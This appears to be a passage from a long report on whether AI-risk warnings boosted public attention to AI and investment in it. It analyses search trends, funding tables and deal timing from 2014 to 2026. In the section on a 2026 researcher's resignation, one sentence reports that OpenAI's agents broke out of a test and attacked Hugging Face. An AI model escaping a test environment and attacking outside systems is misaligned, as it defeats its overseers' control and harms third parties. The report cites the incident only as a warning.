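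The safety money partly depends on the success of the laboratories, too. Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle that will reinvest the returns, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025), and Berger expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy. If Anthropic prospers, its worried shareholders will have more to spend on safety, but also more to lose from a law that slows the company down. By contrast, Tallinn had pledged the value of 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, each year, so his 2024 commitment of $42 million didn't depend on any AI company.

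### What the donors said later

Musk told the jury that he "was a fool who provided them free funding to create a startup", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. He was complaining that others had turned his charity into a company worth about $800 billion. He expressed regret about speeding up the race two months later.

Tallinn's regret is about the danger of AI. In April 2023 he told Semafor that "Plan A failed", and he was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign the pause letter. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company doesn't sign petitions as a matter of policy. From the start, Tallinn had welcomed a lab focused on safety but also thought that founding another lab was "proliferation". He still considered Anthropic far more careful than its competitors, but he wasn't sure that anyone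 should be doing the work, and he wanted governments to limit the computing power used to train new models.

He has kept to a policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, though he concedes that critics have a fair point if the policy is judged as a rule for everyone in his position. He says it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had refused to invest. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, so the proceeds arrive slowly, and much of the money might come too late to help if dangerous AI were only a few years away.

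Karnofsky has defended the OpenAI grant, though he accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and that OpenAI had contributed to the progress and the hype. He thought OpenAI took the risks more seriously than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place, and that the grant had given Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions. Both points depend on a guess about that hypothetical company. Berger raised the opposite possibility in 2021, citing the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that effective altruists' concern about AI had helped cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger didn't endorse this view, but he said he had seen little effort in the movement to grapple with it.

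At least one person from the same circles declined to invest. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime participant in the rationalists' discussions, has written that he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk, or become biased in the company's favour.

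## Search and news attention around the warnings

Tallinn came to fear AI through a private conversation, but a book or an open letter can influence founders and investors only if they notice it. The easiest way to measure that attention is to count searches, news articles and social media posts. These counts don't show whether people want to stop AGI or invest in it, so a rise after a warning is consistent with the awareness hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

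### What Google Trends measures

The usual source for search data is Google Trends, a free tool that plots a search's popularity over time. Google takes a sample of searches, divides the number for a phrase by all searches in the same place and period, and rescales the results so that the highest point is 100, so the graph doesn't show how many people searched. Google News Initiative's *google trends understanding the data* explains that a falling line means the phrase makes up a smaller share of all searches. The number of people searching for it may still be growing.

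The scale also depends on the dates a researcher chooses. Suppose searches for a phrase peaked at 2 per million in spring 2023 and at 40 per million in September 2026 (invented figures). The spring peak would be 100 on a graph that ends in December 2023, but only 5 on one that runs to the end of 2026. An ordinary week at 10 on the first graph would be below 1 on the second. Someone looking only at the longer graph might conclude that the 2023 warnings had attracted hardly any interest.

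Google Trends can track either a search term, which matches the words people type, or a topic, which groups searches about the same thing in any wording or language. The difference matters for "AGI", which in the United States also means adjusted gross income, a figure on tax returns. Americans look that up before the mid-April filing deadline, which in 2023 fell a few weeks after GPT-4 and the pause letter came out. Using the topic avoids this problem if Google sorts each search correctly, but outsiders can't inspect the sorting.

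Google Trends data are least reliable for rare phrases. Google shows these as 0 and adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy, which can look like sudden spikes when few people are searching. Phrases like "AI extinction" were probably rare before 2023, so the earlier data in a before-and-after comparison are less reliable. Google also warns that Trends is not a poll, since a spike shows only that many people searched for something, not why.

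### Attention before ChatGPT

News coverage of AI was increasing well before the famous warnings. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) used crowdsourced ratings to identify news articles about AI from 1986 to 2016. Their share of each year's articles was lowest in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009, nearly five years before *Superintelligence*. The paper does not settle the cause, but notes that the rise followed advances in deep learning and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, in California. The researchers discussed the long-term future of their field, including the possibility of losing control of AI, so an early warning may have contributed a little.

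The warnings of 2014 seem to have changed what people said about AI more than how much they discussed it. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020) analysed Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 and found that people mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk. This association became popular after the last quarter of 2014, which the paper attributes to the public positions of experts. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that AI could end the human race, a few months after Bostrom's book appeared. This is fairly good evidence that prominent people can popularise an idea. But Twitter users who repeat Hawking's warning aren't necessarily more interested in building AI, and yearly newspaper counts are too coarse to show whether the open letter of January 2015 increased coverage for a week or a year.

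### Spring 2023

ChatGPT's release increased news coverage of AI more than any earlier warning had. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counted articles from a set of news sites and found that the monthly average rose from 132 in the six months before the release to 842 afterwards. Google searches followed the same pattern. Some outlets had hardly covered AI before the release, and only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles counted came from the six months before it. The later average probably includes some coverage of the warnings of spring 2023, but the increase began at the end of November 2022, almost four months before the pause letter.

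Most of this coverage was not about extinction. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) had coders sort Swedish articles from the same period by the kind of risk they described. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks increased most, and those about long-term risks increased less. Most articles had no central argument about risk. One urged Sweden to invest in data so as not to fall behind other countries. This article shows how a release alone can produce calls for investment.

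The effects of that spring's five events are hard to separate. Weekly Google Trends figures run from Sunday to Saturday, so GPT-4, released on 14 March, falls in the week that began on the 12th. The pause letter is dated 22 March, in the following week, which also includes the release of Bard. Most press reports of the letter came out on 29 March, the same day as Yudkowsky's TIME article, so even daily figures can't separate their effects. Many people were also still trying out GPT-4 two weeks after its release.

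The effects of Hinton's departure from Google, reported on 1 May, and the extinction statement of 30 May are easier to separate from those of other events. The news of Hinton's departure came more than a month after the letter and nine days before Google's next release, and the statement came almost three weeks after that release. A spike in searches for "AI extinction" on 30 May would almost certainly be due to the statement. A rise in searches for AI shares that week would be much harder to interpret, because Nvidia had announced its sales forecast six days earlier.

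### The Forum analysis

The most careful published attempt to study the warnings with search data appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023. Its author tested a related claim, that attention to existential risk took attention away from AI's current harms, such as biased algorithms and the unpaid use of copyrighted work. Several critics had asserted this that summer and others had denied it, but neither side had offered much evidence. The author, who works in AI governance and disclosed being closer to those who worry about existential risk, examined searches, social media followers, government policy, grants and a comparison with environmentalism.

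For the searches, the author assumed a simple causal structure, which comes down to two equations:

X = aG + v

Y = bX + cG + u

X is search interest in existential risk, G is general interest in AI, and Y is interest in some other topic, such as copyright. The letters a, b and c measure how strongly one kind of interest affects another, and u and v stand for everything else. A release like GPT-4 raises G, which in turn raises both X and Y. Comparing moments with the same level of G removes this common influence and leaves b, the effect of interest in existential risk on interest in the other topic.

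The author fitted the model to Google data from 1 January 2022 onwards. The table gives each estimate of b, with the range that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time if the model is right. It also shows how interest changed between the months after ChatGPT's launch and the period after the spring's burst of attention, and both measures are in standard deviations. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations moves a topic from its middle value to about its 62nd percentile, so most effects are small.

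| Search topic | Effect of interest in existential risk (95% interval) | Change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | 0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | 0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | 1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 1.3 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 0.1 (−0.16 to 0.30) | −0.5 |
| Emily M. Bender | 0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) | −0.1 |
| Joy Buolamwini | −0.1 (−0.24 to 0.13) | 0.3 |
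| Timnit Gebru | 0.2 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.1 |
| Deborah Raji | −0.1 (−0.38 to 0.10) | 0.3 |
| Meredith Whittaker | 0.1 (−0.06 to 0.35) | 0.6 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | −0.1 (−0.36 to 0.13) | 0.3 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 (−0.13 to 0.29) | 0.9 |
| Alan Turing Institute | −0.0 (−0.26 to 0.17) | −0.2 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | 0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) | 0.3 |
| Partnership on AI | −0.1 (−0.30 to 0.03) | 1.0 |

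The people in the table are critics of AI's current harms, and the organisations mostly work on those harms. The author concluded that attention to existential risk had not reduced interest in current harms, except possibly for copyright. The interval for AI ethics is also below zero, but only just. The intervals for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League are above zero, perhaps because journalists writing about the extinction statement asked its critics for a response. With fourteen topics, chance alone would produce fewer than one interval that excludes zero on average, so some of these four associations are probably real.

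As a check, the author ran the same model on people known for their work on AI safety, for whom interest in existential risk should clearly increase searches. In the model, this interest raised searches for Bostrom and Yudkowsky by 0.1 standard deviations, for the campaigner Max Tegmark by 0.2 and for the computer scientist Stuart Russell by 0.3, but lowered searches for the researcher Paul Christiano by 0.1. The author found this broadly reassuring. But the effect for Yudkowsky is suspiciously small, since his article helped put existential risk in the news that spring, so the model may be missing much of the effect it is meant to measure.

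The author called the evidence weak, mainly because the model probably omits some confounders, and listed three possible explanations for the increases in the last column. Attention to existential risk might not affect interest in the other topics, its effect might have ended when the attention faded, or other causes might have outweighed it. By late 2023, interest in existential risk and in its best-known advocates had indeed fallen back towards its earlier level, so the burst of attention lasted months at most.

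Most of the other evidence also went against the distraction claim. Critics of current harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring as before. President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as more extreme dangers, and groups working on current harms continued to receive grants. The British government's AI safety summit in November fitted the claim better, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

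### Using the same design to study interest in AGI

A researcher could keep the equations and use search volume as Y. They could use searches for AGI as a topic to test whether warnings spread interest in the idea, searches for machine-learning courses as a proxy for wanting to build AI, and searches for AI shares as a proxy for wanting to invest. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and its results would be harder to trust than those of the Forum analysis.

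The Forum model assumes that general interest in AI affects interest in existential risk but not the reverse. According to the awareness hypothesis, a warning makes people more interested in AI, and that interest then leads some of them to invest. If so, holding general interest constant removes part of the warning's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rise of one standard deviation in attention to existential risk raises general interest in AI by 0.5, and each unit of general interest raises searches for AI shares by 0.6. Attention to existential risk also raises those searches directly by 0.1. The total effect is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, but a researcher who holds general interest constant will find only 0.1, a quarter of the total.

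If a researcher doesn't hold general interest in AI constant, the effects of every model release will look like effects of warnings. Even if she does, a release can affect searches for both human extinction and AGI in ways that general interest doesn't capture. Someone who has just watched GPT-4 pass a difficult exam might look up both, while most people searching for "AI" want help with their homework. Her estimate of the warnings' effect would then be too high. The other error would make it too low, and nobody knows the size of either, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction.

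Searches also reveal little about motives. A student who looks up a machine-learning course after reading the pause letter may want to join OpenAI or work on safety. Someone who searches for AGI may be frightened. Even if the warnings inspired a dozen future founders, their searches would not show up in data that report rare queries as 0. This approach is better suited to investors, who are numerous, but they had the strongest other reasons to search in 2023, including rising share prices.

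### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Researchers don't seem to have published any time series of searches or news coverage around the warnings of 2025. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls *AI 2027* viral. But Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, said in September 2026 that his side's message "never broke containment until now", according to Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun*.

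He was talking about the response to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In seven posts on X, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was "not a marketing stunt", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He had joined only four months earlier and left before any of his shares vested, so, as he told Axios, he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

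Few warnings have such a clear record of how quickly attention came and went. The post had more than 90 million views in its first 24 hours, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt jeder Jacob Coxon*. On 13 September, the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) gave the total as 169 million. Kiến Thức's *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030* put it at about 171 million in just under a week. More than half of the views came on the first day, and the figures roughly fit new views halving every day. X counts repeat views and people who scroll past, which means far fewer than 171 million people read the post.

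Search data are more dramatic but less useful. Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de inteligencia artificial?* reported that Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000 percent in September compared with August. The article doesn't give the starting number, so the rise could be from 20 searches to 1,020 or from 20,000 to 1.02 million. Google Trends labels any rise above 5,000 percent "Breakout", so the figure may come from that label rather than an exact measurement. The article also relies on a report by the learning app Nibble that linked a rise in searches for survival skills to people's dependence on their phones.

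Other resignations had attracted much less attention than Coxon's. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with that of Jan Leike, a safety researcher whose resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but this overstates the similarity, because Leike complained that safety had come second to "shiny products" and Coxon predicted that everyone might die. Still, Sharma's resignation drew much less attention than Coxon's even though Sharma wrote that the world was "in peril".

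Lichtenberg suggests two explanations. One is that public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so by September many people were ready to think badly of the AI industry. The other is an availability cascade, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe as a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can start almost by accident and can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Coxon asked only about ten people to share his post, but Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, passed it to his 50,000 followers within ten minutes, and the *Wall Street Journal* and CNN both carried the warning that day. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

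Coxon's post also came five days after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, an incident Coxon cited as a warning shot. The rollout alone can't explain why his post spread and Sharma's didn't, but it may explain some of the rise in searches for AI that month. As in March 2023, the timing makes it hard to separate the effect of a warning from that of a release.

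In February 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer's post "Something Big Is Happening" also reached a large audience. It drew well over 100 million views, according to Stewartson (2026), in *AI could kill all humans!*, a hostile account that attributes the post to an AI investor. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* describes the post as a warning that began by asking readers to think back to February 2020, just before the pandemic. Because the post was about rapid progress in AI, it could both frighten readers and interest investors.

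Most of the recorded reactions to Coxon were fearful. Hindustan Times describes parents questioning a congressman at a hockey game, members of a Miami church asking their minister about AI, and a software executive whose customers had begun preparing for hackers. Reporters covering a scare were unlikely to look for people it had tempted to invest. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, in which 69 percent of 1,277 American adults said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That figure also reflects Amodei's 12 September essay, which proposed pacing AI development, so it measures attention to the companies as well as to Coxon.

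Later warnings coincided with other major news. On 5 November METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, reported that development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly with help from AI. Mother Jones notes that the report came out in a week dominated by the American midterm elections. In the same month Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned that superintelligence was arriving. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he was implicitly reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. Someone who looked up superintelligence at the time might have been responding to the warning, the claimed proof or both.

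## Investment in AI companies before and after the warnings

Funding records test the awareness hypothesis more directly than searches do, because someone who looks up superintelligence after a warning may never invest in it. The records give the hypothesis little support. Investment in AI grew at a steady rate in the years around *Superintelligence* and the open letter of January 2015, and it fell in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. Funding for generative AI surged in 2023, but the largest deal came two months before the pause letter.

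### The yearly totals

The longest series of AI investment data comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It starts in 2013 and covers private investment (venture capital and private equity), acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. In 2025 private investment made up $344.7 billion of the $581.7 billion total. Two reports from data firms are narrower. CB Insights' *State of AI* (2024) covers share purchases in private AI companies, and PitchBook's *Q4 2023 Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Report Preview* covers venture capital.

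| Year | Stanford HAI, all corporate investment ($ billion) | Change on the year before | CB Insights ($ billion) | PitchBook ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | | | |
| 2014 | 19.0 | +31% | | |
| 2015 | 25.4 | +34% | | |
| 2016 | 33.8 | +33% | | |
| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% | | |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% | | 61.9 |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% | | 60.5 |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% | 39.2 | 74.4 |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% | 89.6 | 143.0 |
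| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% | 58.7 | 96.6 |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% | 52.1 | 90.9 |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% | | |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% | | |

The counts differ widely in size, but all show investment peaking in 2021 and falling in 2022 and 2023. Figures from different editions of the AI Index report are not comparable. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) put the total for 2020 at $67.9 billion and growth that year at 40 percent. The 2026 edition puts the 2020 total at more than three times that amount and growth at 115 percent.

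Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025), which uses a similar dataset, explains why such numbers are rough. Investors often keep the size of a deal secret, and the compilers fill the gap with the median of similar deals. They identify AI companies by keywords and industry tags, so they include some firms that hardly work on AI and miss others that do. One large acquisition can distort the total for a whole year. The data also leave out what listed companies spend on their own research, so they would not show it if a warning had persuaded Google to double DeepMind's budget.

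### After *Superintelligence* and the 2015 letter

If Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico letter had drawn in many investors, investment growth should have picked up in 2015 or 2016. In Stanford HAI's series, it was 31 percent in 2014, 34 percent in 2015 and 33 percent in 2016. These numbers are rough enough to hide an effect of a few percentage points, but probably not a large one.

Investors had been turning to AI for some time before the book. AI start-ups received about 3 percent of the world's venture capital in 2012 and 15 percent in 2016, according to OECD figures cited by the American think tank ITIF (2022). The rise began around the time of deep learning's first famous success, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

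Most of the companies that received the money were not trying to build AGI. According to CB Insights (2016), the number of deals with AI start-ups grew from roughly 70 in 2011 to nearly 400 in 2015, but this count includes firms that apply AI to finance, health care or advertising. Funding rose 65 percent in 2014 because of four rounds of more than $100 million each. These went to Avant, which makes personal loans; InsideSales.com, which sells software to sales teams; Butterfly Network, a medical diagnostics company; and Sentient Technologies, a deep-learning start-up.

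A narrower count covers only start-ups that develop AI technology, the group a warning about AGI should help most. CB Insights found that their funding reached a record $201 million in the last quarter of 2014, soon after the book came out, but Sentient's round made up more than half of it. They raised $121 million in the next quarter, when the letter appeared. CB Insights (2016) reported $101 million for the last quarter of 2015 and $83 million for the first quarter of 2016, although the number of deals reached a five-year high. These totals are small enough that a single round can reverse the trend.

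Growth sped up later, jumping to 59 percent in 2017 in Stanford HAI's series. A count by PwC and CB Insights, reported by PYMNTS, shows average growth of 28 percent a year from 2015 to 2017 and then 72 percent in 2018. The timing of both increases fits AlphaGo better than Bostrom's warning. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, surprising many who had thought computers were years away from doing so.

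China's part in the acceleration also suggests that the book mattered little. According to Science|Business' *Total estimated investments in AI start-ups ($ billion), 2011-2017*, Chinese start-ups attracted 3 percent of the world's AI investment in 2015 and 36 percent in 2017. Applying these shares to Stanford HAI's totals implies that investment outside China grew by about 39 percent over the two years, or 18 percent a year, which is slower than before. This estimate is crude because the two sources count different deals. Go is popular in China, so AlphaGo may have had a special effect there, and the government's AI plan of July 2017 may have had one too. Nobody has measured either effect, and some investors who read the book in 2014 may well have waited until 2017 to invest.

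These yearly totals also can't show whether warnings influenced a few founders and donors, the effect with the best evidence, which the 2015 emails suggest. OpenAI relied on donations in its early years, and donations don't count as investment. Musk gave about $38 million over several years, equal to roughly 0.1 percent of the corporate total for 2016 alone.

### 2023, quarter by quarter

CB Insights also reports funding by quarter and separates out deals of $100 million or more. Subtracting those from the total gives the money that went into smaller deals.

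| Quarter | All AI funding ($ billion) | Deals of $100 million or more ($ billion) | Smaller deals ($ billion) | Number of deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 1,162 |
| Q2 2022 | 16.5 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 1,028 |
| Q3 2022 | 10.6 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 896 |
| Q4 2022 | 11.7 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 815 |
| Q1 2023 | 17.5 | 12.2 | 5.3 | 997 |
| Q2 2023 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 960 |
| Q3 2023 | 11.8 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 925 |
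| Q4 2023 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 878 |
| Q1 2024 | 13.1 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 739 |

Most of the jump in AI funding in the first quarter of 2023 came from one deal. AI Impacts (2023), a research group, tracked monthly funding up to 28 March 2023, the day before most of the press reported the pause letter. It attributed a spike in January to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, then the largest ever in an AI company.

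Funding fell 31 percent in the quarter after the letter if this deal is included. If the deal is left out as exceptional, funding rose 61 percent, from $7.5 billion to $12.1 billion. Someone looking for an effect of the letter could choose the second figure, although $12.1 billion is hardly more than investors had spent in the last quarter of 2022. CB Insights' *State of AI* (2023) initially put funding for the first quarter of 2023 at $5.4 billion, a fall of 43 percent, presumably because it had left out Microsoft's investment. It also counted only 554 deals, against 997 in the later edition.

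The smaller deals are a better guide to what ordinary investors did, since no single buyer dominates them. They totaled between $5.3 billion and $6.1 billion in every quarter from the end of 2022 to the end of 2023, with no visible rise after the letter or the extinction statement. These totals are steady enough that a lasting 50 percent rise would have been visible, but a 10 percent rise would not.

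Start-ups of all kinds had trouble raising money in 2023, partly because interest rates were high, and this could have hidden a positive effect of the warnings. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Startups Acquired $42.5B Across 2,500 Equity Rounds in Past Year* (2024), using CB Insights data, reports that venture funding as a whole fell 42 percent in 2023, while AI funding fell only 10 percent. Generative AI's share of AI funding rose from 8 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2023, so funding for all other AI roughly halved. ChatGPT would explain this shift well, but a letter about systems more powerful than GPT-4 also points investors towards the companies that make them. The shift alone therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

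### The large deals and their dates

Estimates of how much investment in generative AI grew in 2023 vary. Swoboda and colleagues cite the highest, a nearly eightfold rise. Fintech News Switzerland, again using CB Insights data, reports a fivefold rise to $21.8 billion. In *Generative AI VC Trends*, a note for PitchBook, Burke (2023) counted $23.2 billion by 15 October, about three and a half times the total for all of 2022.

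Burke's count is the most useful because it separates investments by the technology giants from conventional venture capital. Microsoft's and Amazon's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection account for $15.3 billion. Microsoft and Amazon funded these deals from their own balance sheets, partly by providing computing services over several years. All other investors together put in $7.9 billion, only about as much as in 2021. Burke concluded that generative AI was "not exempt" from the slump in venture capital, though it was doing better than other fields.

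The table lists the main deals, with dates and sums from S&P Global (2024), Tech Brew (2024), SiliconANGLE (2023), Carta (2023) and the sources already named.

| When | Investor and company | Sum | Before or after the pause letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022, in the press in February 2023 | Google in Anthropic | $300 million or $500 million (reports differ) | Before |
| January 2023 | Microsoft in OpenAI | $10 billion | Two months before |
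| By the summer of 2023 | Microsoft, Nvidia and others in Inflection | $1.3 billion | Probably two to four months after |
| September 2023 | Amazon in Anthropic | Up to $4 billion | Six months after |
| December 2023 | Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed and others in Mistral | $415 million | Almost nine months after |

Microsoft's deal makes up 43 percent of Burke's total, so the letter can have influenced at most the remaining 57 percent. The actual maximum is lower, because the $7.9 billion from other investors includes everything they invested between January and March.

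Deals also lag behind the decisions that lead to them, sometimes by many months, because investors must choose a company, study its accounts and negotiate a price and contract, and the company may then delay the announcement. ElevenLabs, a start-up that makes synthetic voices, closed an $18.5 million round on 1 May 2023, the day the press reported Hinton's departure from Google, so its investors must have been negotiating before they could have read about him. Similarly, Microsoft and OpenAI may have begun talking before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and if S&P Global has the date right, Google may have decided to invest in Anthropic before then too. Some of the investment that people usually credit to ChatGPT may therefore have been prompted more by what these investors had already seen of the technology in private.

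Databases can also record an investment months after the decision to make it. Amazon committed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and PitchBook counted the whole sum in that quarter. CB Insights lists a $2.8 billion investment by Amazon on 27 March 2024, evidently part of the same commitment. That investment makes up a fifth of the quarter's AI funding and could be mistaken for an effect of a warning in early 2024, although Amazon had made the decision the previous September.

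If the pause letter or the extinction statement brought in new investors, most of their deals should have closed in the second half of 2023 or later. The number of generative AI rounds fell from 146 in the second quarter to 107 in the third, according to PitchBook data reported by CFO Dive. Their total value rose about 39 percent to $6.1 billion, but without Amazon's $4 billion it would have fallen by about half. Burke told CFO Dive that interest was still high, but that much of the funding had been "front-loaded into Q1 and Q2" and the leading companies now had plenty of money.

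Amazon's decision came late enough for the warnings to have influenced it, but it also came eight months after Microsoft, its main rival in cloud computing, had tied itself to OpenAI. Burke explains that AI start-ups need enormous amounts of computing power, so cloud companies offer them money in return for a promise to use the cloud companies' servers. Deals with corporate investors made up 90 percent of generative AI funding by value in 2023, up from 41 percent in 2022.

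In later years the totals depend even more on a few companies. Struta (2024), writing for S&P Global, reported over $20 billion for generative AI start-ups in the first three quarters of 2024, against $22.7 billion in the whole of 2023. The 2024 figure includes $6 billion that Musk's xAI raised in the second quarter and $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in the third. Struta (2025) reported almost $48 billion for the first quarter of 2025, of which $40 billion was the OpenAI round that closed just before *AI 2027* came out. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* reports that very large deals made up about 73 percent of AI venture investment in 2025. A quarterly total now depends mostly on whether one or two companies happened to finish raising money before the quarter ended.

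### The argument over causation

Of the academics who have examined the *Nature* editors' claim about investment, Swoboda and colleagues did so most directly. They found no evidence for it and thought ChatGPT was the simpler explanation. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which would look bad if its pause letter had helped the laboratories raise money. Readers therefore have some reason to check the argument carefully, though it still has to be judged on its merits.

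The finding of "no evidence" is the weaker part, because it matters only if somebody has looked for the effect with a method able to find it, and Swoboda and colleagues don't report a test of their own. As the example with quarterly funding showed, the usual methods would detect only a huge jump. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that warnings raised AI investment, then learns of a test that found no effect. If the test had a 30 percent chance of catching a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm (invented figures), she should lower her estimate to about 42 percent, whereas she would have no reason to lower it if no one had run a test.

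The other part of the argument, that ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, has more support. Microsoft invested before the famous warnings of that year, the number of AI deals rose by 22 percent in the quarter after ChatGPT came out, and the biggest sums went to companies with chatbots or the models behind them. Few people dispute that ChatGPT explains most of the surge. The dates don't rule out an additional effect from the warnings, which might, for example, have made Amazon's managers a little more willing to pay $4 billion for a share in a laboratory whose technology some scientists thought could end the world.

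Swoboda and colleagues also object that many warnings, such as those about biological weapons, don't portray AI as a machine that every country and company must own. This is true of some warnings, but not of the best-known ones. The pause letter, for example, asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually outnumber and outsmart them.

### The reasons investors gave

Investors who explained their investments in 2023 and 2024 mostly talked about products, customers and competitors. Turow, of the venture capital firm Madrona, told Carta that every chief executive and board was asking "What's our generative AI strategy?" and that everyone needed to work out what AI meant for them. Another interviewee, Laretto, called the speed of development "pretty alarming", but he seemed to mean it as praise, since his example was three people building something impressive in three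 weeks of coding.

Market analysts describe the same motives. Melissa Incera told S&P Global (2024) that generative AI "gave investors something to be excited about" while high interest rates and an uncertain economy were slowing deals in general. An accounting firm's report cited by CFO Dive dates the surge of interest to ChatGPT's launch.

None of these people mentioned the pause letter, the extinction statement or human extinction. That counts somewhat against the hypothesis, but a handful of interviews with the business press is weak evidence. An investor whom the letter had persuaded that AGI was close might still prefer to talk about customer demand, because it sounds more sensible to the pension funds whose money she manages. Investors' confidential memos to colleagues would be better evidence, but few from 2023 have become public.

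On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Altman, the head of OpenAI, emailed its board about plans for open models, which anybody can download. Willison quotes the email, which came out in Musk's lawsuit, in *26 posts tagged "sam-altman"*. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models, and wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

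The idea is that a start-up can't easily raise money to build something a rival gives away. Altman was writing privately to his board, so he had less reason to flatter himself or anyone else than in his tweet about Yudkowsky. He treated product releases as a way to influence where investors put their money, and he didn't mention public opinion or the dangers of AI in this passage.

His plan also gives a reason to doubt that a release always draws money into the field. A free model might raise interest in AI as a whole but leave new competitors to OpenAI short of funding. ChatGPT, which people could use but not copy, had the opposite effect on rivals, since Anthropic, Inflection and Mistral all raised large sums within about a year of its launch.

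### OpenAI's fundraising in September 2026

A more recent example is OpenAI's fundraising after a run of unusually prominent warnings, including Coxon's resignation post and Amodei's essay on pacing AI development. At the end of September 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, about 64 percent above its March valuation of $852 billion.

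OpenAI's sales had grown at least as fast. The Business Times reported that its annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was over $20 billion in 2025 and over $40 billion by mid-August 2026. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put annual recurring revenue, a similar measure, near $70 billion. The August and September figures may not be comparable, because together they would mean that revenue rose by up to 75 percent in under seven weeks. At $70 billion, the new valuation would be about 20 times revenue.

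If the warnings had convinced investors that OpenAI's technology was worth much more than its sales suggested, investors should have been willing to pay more for each dollar of revenue. The reported figures don't show this, though uncertainty about revenue makes the comparison rough. Investors also had a new product, GPT-6 Astra, to consider. The $1.4 trillion was the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking, not necessarily one that investors had accepted.

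## Share prices on the days of warnings

Shares trade every weekday, so researchers can use their prices to distinguish between events that quarterly funding totals combine. For example, they can check whether AI companies gained value when the press reported the pause letter or two weeks earlier, when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlisted, so the relevant shares are those of their large backers, the makers of their chips, and a few small companies that investors treated as bets on AI.

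### C3.ai and the pause letter

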